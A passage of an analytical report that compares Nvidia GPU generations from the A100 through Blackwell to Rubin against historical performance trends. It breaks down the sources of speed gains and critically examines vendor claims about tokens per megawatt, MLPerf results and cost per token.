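The second verdict depends on whether the chips are dated by announcement or by shipping. insideHPC's *At GTC, NVIDIA Launches Hopper Architecture and 80 Billion Transistor GPU* (2022) reported the H100's announcement in March 2022, 22 months after the A100's. Over 22 months the expected gains fall to 1.7 and 2.6, and the H100 beats both trends, with gains 1.8 and 1.2 times those expected. Shipping dates are fairer here, because customers could buy the A100 on the day it was announced but had to wait more than six months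 for the H100.

Three changes multiply to give the H100's 3.17-fold increase. The number of streaming multiprocessors rose from 108 to 132, a factor of 1.22. Tensor cores did twice as much per clock cycle, and the clock ran about 30% faster, as Wccftech reported. The die was slightly smaller than the A100's, at 814 square millimetres against 826, but a newer manufacturing process fitted 48% more transistors onto it. Nvidia also raised the chip's power limit from 400 watts to 700.

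Nvidia described the gain as an order of magnitude and, in its account of the Hopper design, promised up to 9 times faster training and up to 30 times faster inference on large language models. Switching from FP16 to FP8 doubles the 3.17-fold gain to 6.3. The rest of the claimed speedup must come from other parts of the system, such as memory and the links between chips, and from choosing favourable cases.

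The gains on benchmarks were smaller. MLPerf is an industry test that times the training of several standard models. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, reports that the first H100 results were up to 6.7 times as fast as the first A100 results. But better software had since made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast. If both maxima refer to the same test, the H100 was about 2.7 times as fast as an A100 running current software. New chips tend to get faster after launch as engineers tune programs for them, so early comparisons probably understate the final gain.

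### From the H100 to the B200 and B300

The B200's 2,250 TFLOP/s is 2.27 times the H100's speed. Nvidia announced and shipped the two chips two years apart, so using announcement dates or shipping dates makes no difference. The expected gains over two years are 1.83 and 2.86, and the ratios of actual to expected gain are 1.24 and 0.80. For the faster rack version, the actual gain is 2.53 and the ratios are 1.38 and 0.88.

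The result reverses when one counts dies. Each B200 die provides 1,125 TFLOP/s, only 14% more than the H100's single die:

| Count | Observed gain | Ratio, 2.3-year doubling | Ratio, 1.32-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per package, server version | 2.27 | 1.24 | 0.80 |
| Per package, rack version | 2.53 | 1.38 | 0.88 |
| Per die, server version | 1.14 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Per die, rack version | 1.26 | 0.69 | 0.44 |

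The Next Platform made the same point at the launch and put the gain at about 25% per die, which fits the rack version. The package as a whole did beat the general trend, but for the same area of silicon, the gain in 16-bit performance was well below it.

Nine months later, the B300 changed the relative speeds of different kinds of arithmetic but kept 16-bit speed the same. The table gives figures per package. Memory capacity and power come from *NVIDIA B300 vs B200*, a comparison by the cloud provider Verda. The other figures are taken or calculated from Nvidia's specifications for its eight-GPU boards and its account of Blackwell Ultra.

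| Measure | B200 | B300 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense FP16 (TFLOP/s) | 2,250 | 2,250 | 1.0 |
| Dense FP8 (TFLOP/s) | 4,500 | 4,500 | 1.0 |
| Dense FP4 (TFLOP/s) | 9,000 | 13,500 | 1.5 |
| Sparse FP4 (TFLOP/s) | 18,000 | 18,000 | 1.0 |
| FP64 (TFLOP/s) | 37 | 1.25 | 0.03 |
| Exponentials (trillions a second) | 5 | 10.7 | 2.1 |
| Memory capacity (GB) | 180 | 270 | 1.5 |
| Power (watts) | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1.1 |

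Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) explain in *NVIDIA GTC 2025* that Nvidia removed many of the 64-bit circuits to make room for 4-bit and 6-bit ones. Dense FP4 speed rose by half. For a customer who serves models in FP4, the new chip is 1.2 times as fast as expected from a doubling every 2.3 years. For one who trains in 16 bits or FP8, it is 0.8 times as fast as expected. The older chip would be better for 64-bit work such as climate simulation.

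The faster exponentials matter because of attention, the step in which a language model weighs the earlier parts of a text against one another. Attention needs exponentials as well as matrix multiplications, and separate circuits calculate them. Patel and colleagues found that an H100 working in FP8 takes about 1,536 clock cycles for the multiplications in a block of attention and another 1,536 for the exponentials. Programmers try to run the two at the same time, so that one adds little or no time to the other.

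Blackwell made FP8 multiplication 2.5 times as fast in its rack version but sped up exponentials by only 11%, from 4.5 to 5 trillion a second. Even if the two overlapped perfectly, attention would speed up by only 11%, because the tensor cores would be idle most of the time. With the B300's faster exponential circuits, the speedup would be about 2.4-fold. These estimates cover only attention, and real programs overlap the two imperfectly, but they show how a chip can improve a good deal with no change in its 16-bit or FP8 speed.

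### Memory lagged until Blackwell

Between the P100 and the B200, 16-bit arithmetic speed rose 106-fold and memory bandwidth 11-fold. A P100 had to do 29 operations for each byte it read from memory to reach full speed. The V100 had to do 139, the A100 about 200 and the H100 295.

The B200 must perform 281 16-bit operations per byte read from memory to reach full speed, slightly fewer than the H100. Its memory bandwidth is 2.4 times that of the H100, released two years earlier, a slightly larger gain than in 16-bit speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the bandwidth of Nvidia's top chips doubled every 2.7 years, which predicts a 1.7-fold gain over two years. Blackwell's bandwidth was therefore about 40% above Nvidia's trend, while its arithmetic speed was below trend.

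Part of that gain was available before Blackwell. The H200, a Hopper chip with newer memory, raised bandwidth from 3.35 to 4.8 TB/s with the same tensor cores. A later version of the A100 had also doubled the memory and raised bandwidth from 1.56 to 2.04 TB/s. The H100 has 1.6 times the bandwidth of that later A100, and the B200 has 1.7 times that of the H200. The B300 did not increase bandwidth further. Nvidia's *DGX B200 Datasheet* (2026) lists 64 TB/s for a server with eight B200s, and the equivalent sheet for eight B300s lists 62.

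### Dally's thousandfold gain

Dally's talk also offered an explanation for a decade of progress. His chart of inference speed starts at 3.94 trillion operations a second, for the K20X of 2012, and ends at 4,000 trillion for the H100. He credited the rise to four sources, whose factors multiply to exactly 1,000:

16 × 12.5 × 2.5 × 2 = 1,000

Dally has since extended the account to Blackwell. In a talk at the National University of Singapore, posted in June 2026 (Dally, 2026, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*), he put the gain at 5,000 times over 12 years. He gave every factor except the one for complex instructions, which would have to be about 13 to produce that total.

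| Source of gain | K20X to H100 | Kepler to Blackwell | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 32 | Models that tolerate 8 or 4 bits |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | About 13 | Matrix multiplication |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 | Nearly all work that arithmetic limits |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 | Models pruned to fit the pattern |
| Second die | None | 2 | Work that can use both dies |
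| Total | 1,000 | About 5,000 | |

The K20X ran neural networks in FP32, a 32-bit number format, because Nvidia had designed it for graphics and scientific computing. In long multiplication, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, so a multiplier for numbers half as long needs about a quarter of the circuitry and energy. Dally's figures for one older manufacturing process roughly agree, with 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a 32-bit floating-point multiplication and 1.1 for a 16-bit one. By this rule, going from 32 bits to 16 and then to 8 cuts the circuitry and energy needed for each multiplication by a factor of about 16.

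Customers do not see that factor when they change formats. An H100 is exactly twice as fast in FP8 as in FP16, because halving a number's length only halves the energy needed to move it around the chip. At that rate, two halvings should contribute a factor of 4. Dally's own update is also consistent with doubling, since his total for formats rose only from 16 to 32, even though he described the step from 8 bits to 4 as saving almost another factor of four.

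Something else must then supply the missing factor of four. Dally's list omits power, which rose from 235 watts for the K20X to up to 700 for the H100. Counting formats as a factor of 4 and power as a factor of 3 gives a total gain of 750 times, and the H100's larger die could account for the rest. The exact split depends on how the factors are counted, but the thousandfold gain did depend on a threefold rise in power.

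Short formats also needed new methods to be useful. A 4-bit number has only sixteen possible values, and spreading them evenly over the full range of a model's weights would waste most of them on a few outliers. Nvidia's researchers found that cutting off the outliers and packing the values where most weights lie makes 4 bits almost as accurate as 6. Blackwell's version of FP4 also gives each group of 16 numbers its own 8-bit scale factor, so each number takes 4.5 bits in total. Nvidia reports that this format's accuracy is often within about 1% of FP8's.

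**Complex instructions.** Before a processor can calculate anything, it has to fetch and decode an instruction and fetch the numbers. Dally puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules, whatever the instruction does. A single 16-bit multiply-accumulate takes only 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead uses 20 times as much energy as the calculation. The first tensor-core instruction did 64 multiply-accumulates for 110 picojoules, plus the 30-picojoule overhead once. Energy per operation, counting multiplies and adds separately, fell from 15.8 picojoules to 1.1. This 14-fold saving is close to Dally's figure of 12.5.

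In *Heeding Huang's Law*, Nvidia's own write-up of the talk, Merritt (2023) says this made GPUs as efficient as dedicated accelerators while keeping them programmable. The overhead is now about 11%, so reducing it further would save little.

**Manufacturing process.** Dally credits Nvidia's move from a 28-nanometre to a 5-nanometre process with only a 2.5-fold gain in performance per watt. The process names stopped describing real dimensions long ago, so they suggest a larger gain. In the 2026 talk, he noted that the spacing of the metal wires, which he considers the dimension that matters, shrank by slightly less than threefold between the 28- and 4-nanometre processes.

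Dally's factor of 2.5 understates the contribution of better manufacturing, though, because his method counts only the modest gain in transistors' energy efficiency and leaves out the large reduction in their size. Wccftech's figures imply that the H100 has 7.6 times as many transistors per square millimetre as Nvidia's K20X-generation chips. Without that increase in density, Nvidia could not have fitted so many tensor cores on one die.

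**Sparsity.** The A100 and its successors skip zeros by storing only the non-zero values and their positions. To prune a model, Nvidia trains it normally, sets the least important weights to zero and then trains the rest a little more. It reported almost no loss of accuracy across dozens of networks. To speed up training itself, a developer would have to remove the weights early on, and in 2020 Nvidia still described doing this without losing accuracy as an open research problem. Patel and colleagues say that no one uses the feature. That is probably an exaggeration, but this factor of two is the easiest to discount.

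How much of the thousandfold gain a user got therefore depends on the work:

| Type of work | K20X | H100 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 on ordinary cores | 3.94 | 67 | 17 |
| Dense FP16 on tensor cores (K20X in FP32) | 3.94 | 989 | 251 |
| Dense FP8 on tensor cores (K20X in FP32) | 3.94 | 1,979 | 502 |
| Sparse FP8 on tensor cores (K20X in FP32) | 3.94 | 3,958 | 1,005 |

The speeds are in TFLOP/s. A 17-fold gain in ten years is a doubling every 2.4 years, almost the same as the long-run trend. Programs that could not use matrix instructions or short number formats therefore sped up at about the usual rate during the decade of Huang's law, and they have gained more slowly since. The B200 reaches about 75 TFLOP/s in FP32, 12% more than the H100, but uses twice the silicon.

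### Silicon, power and design in the Blackwell step

The update from 1,000 to 5,000 also breaks down Blackwell's advertised fivefold gain over Hopper into a factor of 2 from FP4, another 2 from the second die and 1.2 from the process. Dally said Nvidia "kind of cheated a little bit" with the second die.

Comparing Blackwell with Hopper at 16 bits excludes the gain from number formats, and more silicon explains most of the remaining 2.27-fold gain. Blackwell has two dies, each as large as Hopper's single die and made on essentially the same process, according to TechInsights' *Blackwell Sets New AI Performance Bar*. Chip analysts had expected Nvidia to move to a 3-nanometre process. Doubling the area accounts for a factor of 2, which leaves a factor of 1.14 for everything else.

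Speed per transistor shows how unusual this was:

| Step | Gain in 16-bit speed | Gain in transistors | Gain in speed per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 to V100 | 5.9 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| V100 to A100 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| A100 to H100 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| H100 to B200 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 0.9 |

Volta and Hopper did much more arithmetic per transistor than the chips before them. Ampere and Blackwell mostly added transistors, which Ampere could do on a single die because its manufacturing process was much better. Blackwell's 16-bit speed per transistor fell by about an eighth. Some of its transistors went into features that 16-bit speed does not measure, such as FP4 circuits, the link between its dies, and connections to other chips that carry twice as much data.

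More power contributed too. The B200's limit is 1,000 watts, 43% above the H100's, but each die gets only 500 watts instead of 700. Speed is the product of the number of dies, the power per die and the speed per watt:

2 × 0.71 × 1.59 = 2.27

Limited to 700 watts at the same efficiency, the whole package would have reached about 1,575 TFLOP/s, a 1.6-fold gain. The slower trend predicts 1.8-fold. The true figure would probably be somewhat higher, because chips tend to use less energy per operation when they run slower. The rack version is 11% faster but uses 20% more power, so it is less efficient.

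The effect of better design is harder to isolate. The improvement is 1.14-fold at equal silicon and about 1.6-fold at equal power. The 1.6 figure includes some of the benefit of the extra silicon, because spreading the work over two dies lets each run at lower power, while the 1.14 figure excludes the energy savings. A fair estimate for design and minor process improvements together lies between the two, below the 1.8 expected from the trend.

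However, using the second die well was a design achievement. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that Nvidia had sold boards with two GPU dies before, such as the Kepler-generation K80, whose dies communicated through a comparatively slow switch on the board. Blackwell's link is much faster and also lets the two dies share a cache. Without that link, a customer would have had two chips, each 14% faster than an H100.

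## Did Nvidia's Rubin generation exceed the trend?

Rubin began shipping in 2026. Like Blackwell, it has two dies per package, so this time its gain over the previous generation is the same per die as per package. The Vera Rubin NVL72 rack links 72 Rubin packages with 36 of Nvidia's Vera processors. The fair comparison is with the two Blackwell rack models of the same size, which use the GB200 and GB300, slightly faster versions of the B200 and B300.

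### Rubin's specifications

| Per package | GB200 | GB300 | Rubin | Gain over GB200 | Gain over GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense FP4 (TFLOP/s) | 10,000 | 15,000 | 35,000 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Sparse FP4 (TFLOP/s) | 20,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Dense FP8 (TFLOP/s) | 5,000 | 5,000 | 17,500 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Dense BF16 (TFLOP/s) | 2,500 | 2,500 | 4,000 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 8 | 8 | 19.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
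| Bandwidth to other packages (TB/s) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Transistors (billions) | 208 | 208 | 336 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Power (watts) | 1,200 | 1,400 | 2,300 (reported) | 1.9 | 1.6 |

Rubin's speeds and bandwidths come from Nvidia's specification sheet. The transistor count comes from *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell* (Mujtaba, 2026), which also reports that TSMC makes the dies on a 3-nanometre process. Analysts had expected Blackwell to make that move.

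The sheet has no power rating. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had raised the power limit by about 500 watts, to 2,300, but had no confirmation from the company. Nvidia's plan for a 100-megawatt data centre makes the figure plausible, because it has room for 40,000 Rubin packages, or 2,500 watts each for the chip and everything around it. But the plan relies on power-management software that, according to Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, fits up to 40% more GPUs into the same power budget. Without a 40% gain, the allowance would be about 3,500 watts per package.

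Nvidia's headline speed for Rubin is 50,000 TFLOP/s for FP4 inference. At the launch in January 2026, Tom's Hardware reported this as five times GB200's speed, and Rubin's 35,000 TFLOP/s for FP4 training as 3.5 times. Both multiples are relative to GB200's 10,000 TFLOP/s without sparsity. Nvidia's sheet now marks Rubin's inference figure as sparse, so the fivefold gain compares Rubin with sparsity to Blackwell without it. With sparsity on both chips, the gain is 2.5-fold. A model that doesn't use sparsity runs at up to 35,000 TFLOP/s on Rubin for both inference and training.

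Rubin's sparsity may prove more useful than the older kind. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, written for SemiAnalysis, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) explain that Rubin can drop two of every four activations (the intermediate values a model calculates as it runs), not just weights, so developers do not need to prune and retrain the model first. In attention, this means discarding half the scores. Nvidia has published no data on how this affects accuracy, and the first benchmark results do not seem to use it.

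### The gain shrinks as the format widens

Mujtaba reported in July 2026 that the first Rubin systems were reaching large technology companies, and Nvidia described the platform as in full production in August. Dating Rubin to the third quarter of 2026 puts it 1.75 years after GB200 and one year after GB300. For GB200, the general trend and Nvidia's own trend predict

2^(1.75 ÷ 2.3) = 1.69 and 2^(1.75 ÷ 1.32) = 2.51

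and for GB300 they predict

2^(1 ÷ 2.3) = 1.35 and 2^(1 ÷ 1.32) = 1.69

Dividing the observed gains by these figures gives the following ratios:

| Dense speed | Over GB200, 2.3-year doubling | Over GB200, 1.32-year doubling | Over GB300, 2.3-year doubling | Over GB300, 1.32-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 2.07 | 1.40 | 1.73 | 1.38 |
| FP8 | 2.07 | 1.40 | 2.59 | 2.07 |
| BF16 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 1.18 | 0.95 |

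Rubin's FP4 and FP8 speeds beat even Nvidia's own trend, which neither Hopper nor Blackwell did in 16-bit speed. Its BF16 speed falls slightly short of the general trend when measured from GB200. At that trend's doubling time of 2.3 years, Rubin's 1.6-fold gain would take about 19 months, and Nvidia took about 21. If Rubin had shipped a quarter earlier, it would have been just above the trend.

Measuring from GB300 makes BF16 growth look faster only because GB300 was no faster than GB200 in that format, so the same gain is spread over nine fewer months. GB200 is the better starting point for any measure that GB300 left unchanged, including FP8 and memory bandwidth.

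Nvidia got the FP8 and FP4 gains mostly by redesigning the tensor cores. Ibarra and colleagues report that each new core does twice as much FP8 or FP4 arithmetic per clock cycle as Blackwell's. The remaining 1.75-fold gain over GB200 must come from more cores and a faster clock. BF16 gained a similar 1.6-fold, so Nvidia seems to have left each core's 16-bit rate about the same. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic also gained about 1.6-fold. Nvidia restored most of the 64-bit speed that it had removed from the B300, with 33 TFLOP/s against the B200's 37.

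A laboratory that trains in FP8 therefore gets a far larger speed increase than usual, while one that needs 16 bits gets a fairly ordinary increase from a chip that draws much more power. At 2,300 watts, Rubin's FP8 speed per watt is 1.8 times GB200's, in line with a doubling every two years, but its BF16 speed per watt is about a sixth lower.

Rubin's design also makes measures of computing power depend more on the number format. FP8 ran twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic on Hopper and Blackwell, but it runs 4.4 times as fast on Rubin. Rubin's TPP is 140,000 in FP4 and FP8 but only 64,000 in BF16. One Rubin package equals 8.8 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's 8-bit count and 4.0 by 16-bit speed, so the choice of format changes the H100-equivalent total for a stock of Rubin chips by a factor of about two.

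### Memory bandwidth

Nvidia changed Rubin's planned memory bandwidth several times before customers got the chip. SemiAnalysis reported an increase to 20.5 TB/s and later said Nvidia was aiming for 22 TB/s to catch up with AMD's MI450. Memory makers struggled to reach that speed, and SemiAnalysis expected early shipments to be nearer 20 TB/s. An earlier specification table, reproduced by Wccftech, lists 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 3.6 TB/s for NVLink, Nvidia's connection between packages. The current sheet lists 19.2 TB/s for memory and 3.0 TB/s for NVLink.

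The reduced figure still gives a 2.4-fold gain in memory bandwidth over GB200. The bandwidth of Nvidia's top chips has doubled every 2.7 years, which predicts a 1.6-fold gain, so Rubin is 50% above that trend. In BF16, Rubin has to do about 210 operations per byte to stay fully busy, compared with about 310 for GB200. In FP8, the requirement rose from 625 to about 910 because arithmetic sped up more than memory.

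Rubin can also save bandwidth by storing weights in about 3 bits each. Each weight becomes a 3-bit index into a table of eight FP8 values, and a block of 512 weights shares one table. The table adds 0.125 bits per weight, for a total of 3.125. The tensor core looks up each value and multiplies in FP8, so the format reduces memory traffic but does not speed up the arithmetic. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that the weights of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, would shrink from about 1,490 gigabytes in a common 4-bit format to 1,090. That would fit in four Rubin packages instead of six. The effect on accuracy is an open question, because each table covers 512 weights, while Nvidia's usual FP4 format adjusts its scale for every 16.

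### What Nvidia and its partners claim

Nvidia's boldest claims for Rubin are about how many tokens (the words or pieces of words a model writes) a system produces per second for each megawatt of power. This figure depends on interactivity, the speed at which each user receives tokens. A system produces far more tokens in total when it serves many users slowly than when it serves a few quickly.

Rubin's measured speed varies widely with the number of requests it handles at once. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives two results for Rubin from MLPerf Endpoints, a new test of how well systems serve AI agents. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced about 48,900 tokens a second, or 32 per user. With five requests at once, it produced 804 tokens a second, or 161 per user, which is five times the speed for each user but 1/61 of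 the total output.

On its product page, Nvidia promises up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt from Rubin as from GB200. The cloud company CoreWeave published the first measurement on an actual rack in July 2026 and also reported a tenfold gain. In August, Nvidia raised its claim to a 30-fold gain over GB300 for AI agents at 160 tokens per second per user. In November, Nvidia (2026) reported a more than tenfold gain over GB300 in MLPerf Endpoints.

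| Claimed gain per unit of power | Baseline | Model and work | Tokens per second per user | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | GB200 | Kimi K2 Thinking, 32,000 tokens in and 8,000 out | "Highly interactive" | Nvidia figure, subject to change |
| 10 | GB200 with 2025 software | DeepSeek R1, 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out | About 150 | CoreWeave measurement |
| Up to 30 | GB300 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, recorded coding sessions | 160 | Nvidia measurement |
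| Over 10 | GB300 | Kimi K3, coding and business agents | 50 | Provisional MLPerf result |

No Rubin specification that matters for this work improved more than 3.5-fold, and the chip uses more power. Improvements of 10-fold or 30-fold therefore need another explanation.

Part of it is arithmetic. Suppose a system writes one token for every user in each step. The step takes a fixed time *a*, for reading the weights and passing data between chips, plus a small extra time *b* for each user. If users want a token every *t* milliseconds, the system can serve (t − a) ÷ b of them. Now suppose that a new system is *k* times as fast in every respect, so that *a* and *b* are both *k* times smaller. Its advantage in total output is

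(kt − a) ÷ (t − a)

Take a = 5 milliseconds, which limits the old system to 200 tokens per second per user, and k = 2:

| Tokens per second per user | Time per token (milliseconds) | Advantage of the new system |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 20 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.0 |
| 150 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| 190 | 5.3 | 21 |

Hardware that is exactly twice as fast can show a 2-fold or a 21-fold advantage, depending only on the output speed at which the two systems are compared. Real systems are more complicated, but the pattern holds for any *k*. At low speeds the ratio approaches the true hardware improvement, and it grows without limit as the speed nears the old system's maximum. The high multiples are real for a customer who needs output that fast, but they do not measure how much the chip improved.

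### SemiAnalysis on the CoreWeave results

CoreWeave's chart compared Rubin with GB200 as it ran in 2025. Ibarra and colleagues added their own benchmark results for GB200 and GB300 from July 2026, converted to the chart's measure of output tokens per megawatt, counting the power of every GPU in the system. They also compared cost per token. The table gives Rubin's advantage in each case.

| Tokens per second per user | Output per megawatt, against GB300 in July 2026 | Output per megawatt, against GB200 in 2025 | Cost per token, against GB200 in July 2026 | Cost per token, against GB200 in 2025 |
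|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | About 2 | Under 3 at low speeds | About 1.5 | A little over 2 at low speeds |
| 150 | Between 2 and 4 | About 10 | Between 1.5 and 3 | Nearly 8 |
| 200 | About 4 | About 6 | About 3 | About 5 |
| 300 | 5.4 | GB200 too slow | GB200 too slow | GB200 too slow |

Rubin's lead over GB300 is 5.4-fold at 300 tokens per second because GB300 is reaching its limit. It can barely serve anyone at that speed, and by 350 only Rubin can serve the model. Up to 100 tokens per second, where GB300 still has plenty of capacity, the lead is about twofold. Even that is above trend, since leading chips' speed per watt has doubled every two years, which implies a 1.4-fold gain in one year.

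CoreWeave's test had several limitations, most of which probably lowered Rubin's results. The rack was a pre-production sample from Dell. The test model, DeepSeek R1, has 671 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, and each request was a single question and answer. Rubin's extra bandwidth should help more with larger models and long agent sessions. SemiAnalysis did not verify the Rubin measurements itself.

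### How much of the gain is software?

The tenfold result at 150 tokens per second comes mainly from the use of an old baseline. At that speed, Rubin's cost per token is nearly eight times lower than that of GB200 with 2025 software, but only 1.5 to 3 times lower than that of GB200 with July 2026 software. Software updates must therefore have cut GB200's own cost per token at least 2.6-fold. The same comparison gives a reduction of only about 1.7-fold at 200 tokens per second and about 1.4-fold at low speeds. Nvidia's chart highlights 150 tokens per second, the speed at which the old software was weakest.

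CoreWeave says it enabled the same optimisations on both systems, including FP4 and processing prompts separately from generating answers. So GB200 already had these features in 2025, but engineers had not yet tuned them well.

There is still an argument for comparing chips at the same age. Rubin's software is new and will improve, as Blackwell's did, so comparing it with a mature GB200 understates what Rubin will eventually deliver. Ibarra and colleagues accept this and expect the gap to grow. But Rubin started with advantages that GB200 lacked. It arrived after an extra year of general progress in serving models, which was not due to the chip. It can also run the kernels, the low-level programs that do the calculations, that engineers had already written for Blackwell. Hopper's kernels did not run on Blackwell, so engineers had to write new ones from scratch. Rubin therefore probably has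 less catching up to do than GB200 had.

For someone choosing what to buy, a comparison on the same date is the right one. It also gives a conservative estimate of the hardware gain, and its main weakness will shrink as Rubin's software matures.

In November 2026, doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* reported that the company's code-optimising system had tripled the B200's peak output on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, compared with vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. The result also beat every comparable published setup on the newer GB300. This software gain is larger than Rubin's lead over GB300 at ordinary speeds, so comparing chip generations means little unless both chips run well-tuned software.

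### Cost per token

Total cost of ownership (TCO) covers the purchase of a system as well as its power, cooling and data centre. Ibarra and colleagues put it at $3.57 an hour per Rubin package, compared with $1.84 for GB200 and $2.36 for GB300. These are costs to a company that owns and operates the hardware. Rental prices are higher. The cost of output follows from

cost per million tokens = TCO per hour × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second per package)

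Rubin costs 1.94 times as much per hour as GB200 and 1.51 times as much as GB300, so it has to produce more tokens by the same factors to match their cost per token. At 350 tokens per second per user, where neither Blackwell system can compete, Rubin's output costs $4.18 per million tokens, which implies that each package produces about 237 tokens a second.

At speeds up to 100 tokens per second, GB200's tokens cost about 1.5 times as much as Rubin's. Since a Rubin package costs 1.94 times as much as a GB200 package, it must produce about 1.5 × 1.94 = 2.9 times as many tokens. This estimate lies between the 2.4-fold gain in bandwidth and the 3.5-fold gain in FP8 and FP4 speed, as expected if the work depends on both. It also exceeds the gains in peak speed expected from the general trend (1.7-fold) and from Nvidia's own trend (2.5-fold).

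Buyers get only part of this gain. If performance per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, the cost per token should have fallen by a factor of 1.8 in the 21 months between GB200 and Rubin. It fell by a factor of only 1.5 at speeds up to 100 tokens per second, but by a factor of three at 200 to 250 tokens per second, well above the trend. The comparison is rough because the long-run figure uses peak speed and purchase price. Still, a company serving ordinary chat at moderate speeds has gained much less from Rubin than one selling very fast output.

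### Agent benchmarks

AI agents place different demands on hardware than chat does. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced SemiAnalysis's open-source benchmark, which replays coding sessions with up to a million tokens of context. Nvidia based its 30-fold claim on this benchmark and published the result before SemiAnalysis had reviewed it.

If the 30-fold gain per megawatt is right, each Rubin package produced roughly 50 times as much as a GB300 package, assuming that power use scales with the chips' power limits. Extra memory cannot explain this, because Rubin has 288 gigabytes, about the same as GB300. Most likely, GB300 was close to its limit at 160 tokens per second per user on a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, perhaps with less tuning than Rubin. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* describes the 30-fold figure as Rubin's largest gain anywhere on the curve.

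vLLM (2026) reports a more moderate gain on the same benchmark, with Rubin producing 7.8 times GB200's output per package at equal interactivity. Rubin also uses more power and costs more, so its output is about four times GB200's per watt of chip power or per dollar of TCO. Nvidia and its partners helped write the report, so it is not independent either, but the gain is easier to reconcile with the hardware.

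The November result in MLPerf Endpoints deserves more suspicion. Nvidia gives enough detail to check it:

| Kimi K3 in MLPerf Endpoints | Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Packages | 32 | 48 |
| Requests at once | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Tokens per second per user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 100.9 | 60 |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 410 | 37 |
| Tokens per second per package | 1,294 | 46 |

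Rubin's advantage is 11-fold per kilowatt and 28-fold per package. Rubin handled 32 requests per package and GB300 handled one, although the two have about the same memory per package and the model's weights would fill only about a tenth of the GB300 system's total. A 2.4-fold gain in bandwidth cannot account for the difference. Either this GB300 setup was close to its speed limit at 56 tokens per second, or it was poorly tuned for Kimi K3. MLCommons, which runs MLPerf, had verified that the GB300 result followed the rules, but its verification does not check whether a system ran as fast as it could. The Rubin result was still provisional.

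Rubin's gain is smaller on MLPerf's older inference test. It first appeared in that test's September 2026 round, according to Schilling's *MLPerf Inference v6.1*. The vLLM developers reported that Rubin reached up to 3.7 times GB300's performance in that round, on a model that handles both images and text.

### Training results

Training tests are a better guide to the chip itself because they don't depend on interactivity. Nvidia (2026) published per-package gains over GB300 from MLPerf's November 2026 training round. The table's DeepSeek-V3 gain is calculated from the training times, 4.14 minutes against 8.03. Nvidia rounds this gain to twofold.

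| Model | Type of work | Gain over GB300 | Ratio, 2.3-year doubling | Ratio, 1.32-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | Language model pretraining | 1.94 | 1.44 | 1.15 |
| gpt-oss 20B | Language model | 1.6 | 1.18 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Language model | 1.6 | 1.18 | 0.95 |
| Llama 2 70B | Fine-tuning | 1.5 | 1.11 | 0.89 |
| FLUX.1 | Image generation | 1.5 | 1.11 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Reinforcement learning | 1.4 | 1.04 | 0.83 |
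| DLRMv4 | Recommendations | 1.4 | 1.04 | 0.83 |

All seven beat the general trend, most of them narrowly, and only DeepSeek-V3 beat Nvidia's own trend. The average gain is about 1.55-fold, much less than the gain in peak speed (2.3-fold in FP4 or 3.5-fold in FP8), because training also depends on memory, links between packages and arithmetic outside the tensor cores.

These results also fall well short of the claim on Nvidia's product page that Rubin trains a model with a quarter of the GPUs needed with GB200. That figure is a projection for a 10-trillion-parameter model. Large models may well gain more than the ones in MLPerf, as DeepSeek-V3's result suggests, but Nvidia has yet to show a fourfold gain in a public test. Tuning will close some of the gap. Nvidia says newer software has cut Rubin's times on three of the seven tests since the company submitted its results, though MLCommons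 has not verified those runs.

### How many Rubin chips are in use?

By November 2026, Nvidia described Rubin racks as generally available through cloud companies around the world. The scale of its test systems suggests that deployment was still at an early stage, since its largest Rubin run in the training round used 1,024 packages, while its largest GB300 run used 10,240. Koparkar (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* that training DeepSeek-V3 took 16 minutes on 256 Rubin packages and about four minutes on 1,024, so the racks work well together at that size.

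Larger installations are planned, including a Japanese project with 27,500 Rubin GPUs that Nvidia has announced. Ibarra and colleagues expect production to grow faster than it did for GB200, because the new rack's computing trays have no internal cables and Nvidia has already fixed many problems with the copper connections that link the packages. Even so, most of Rubin's effect on the world's total computing power will come after 2026.

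### Verdicts by metric

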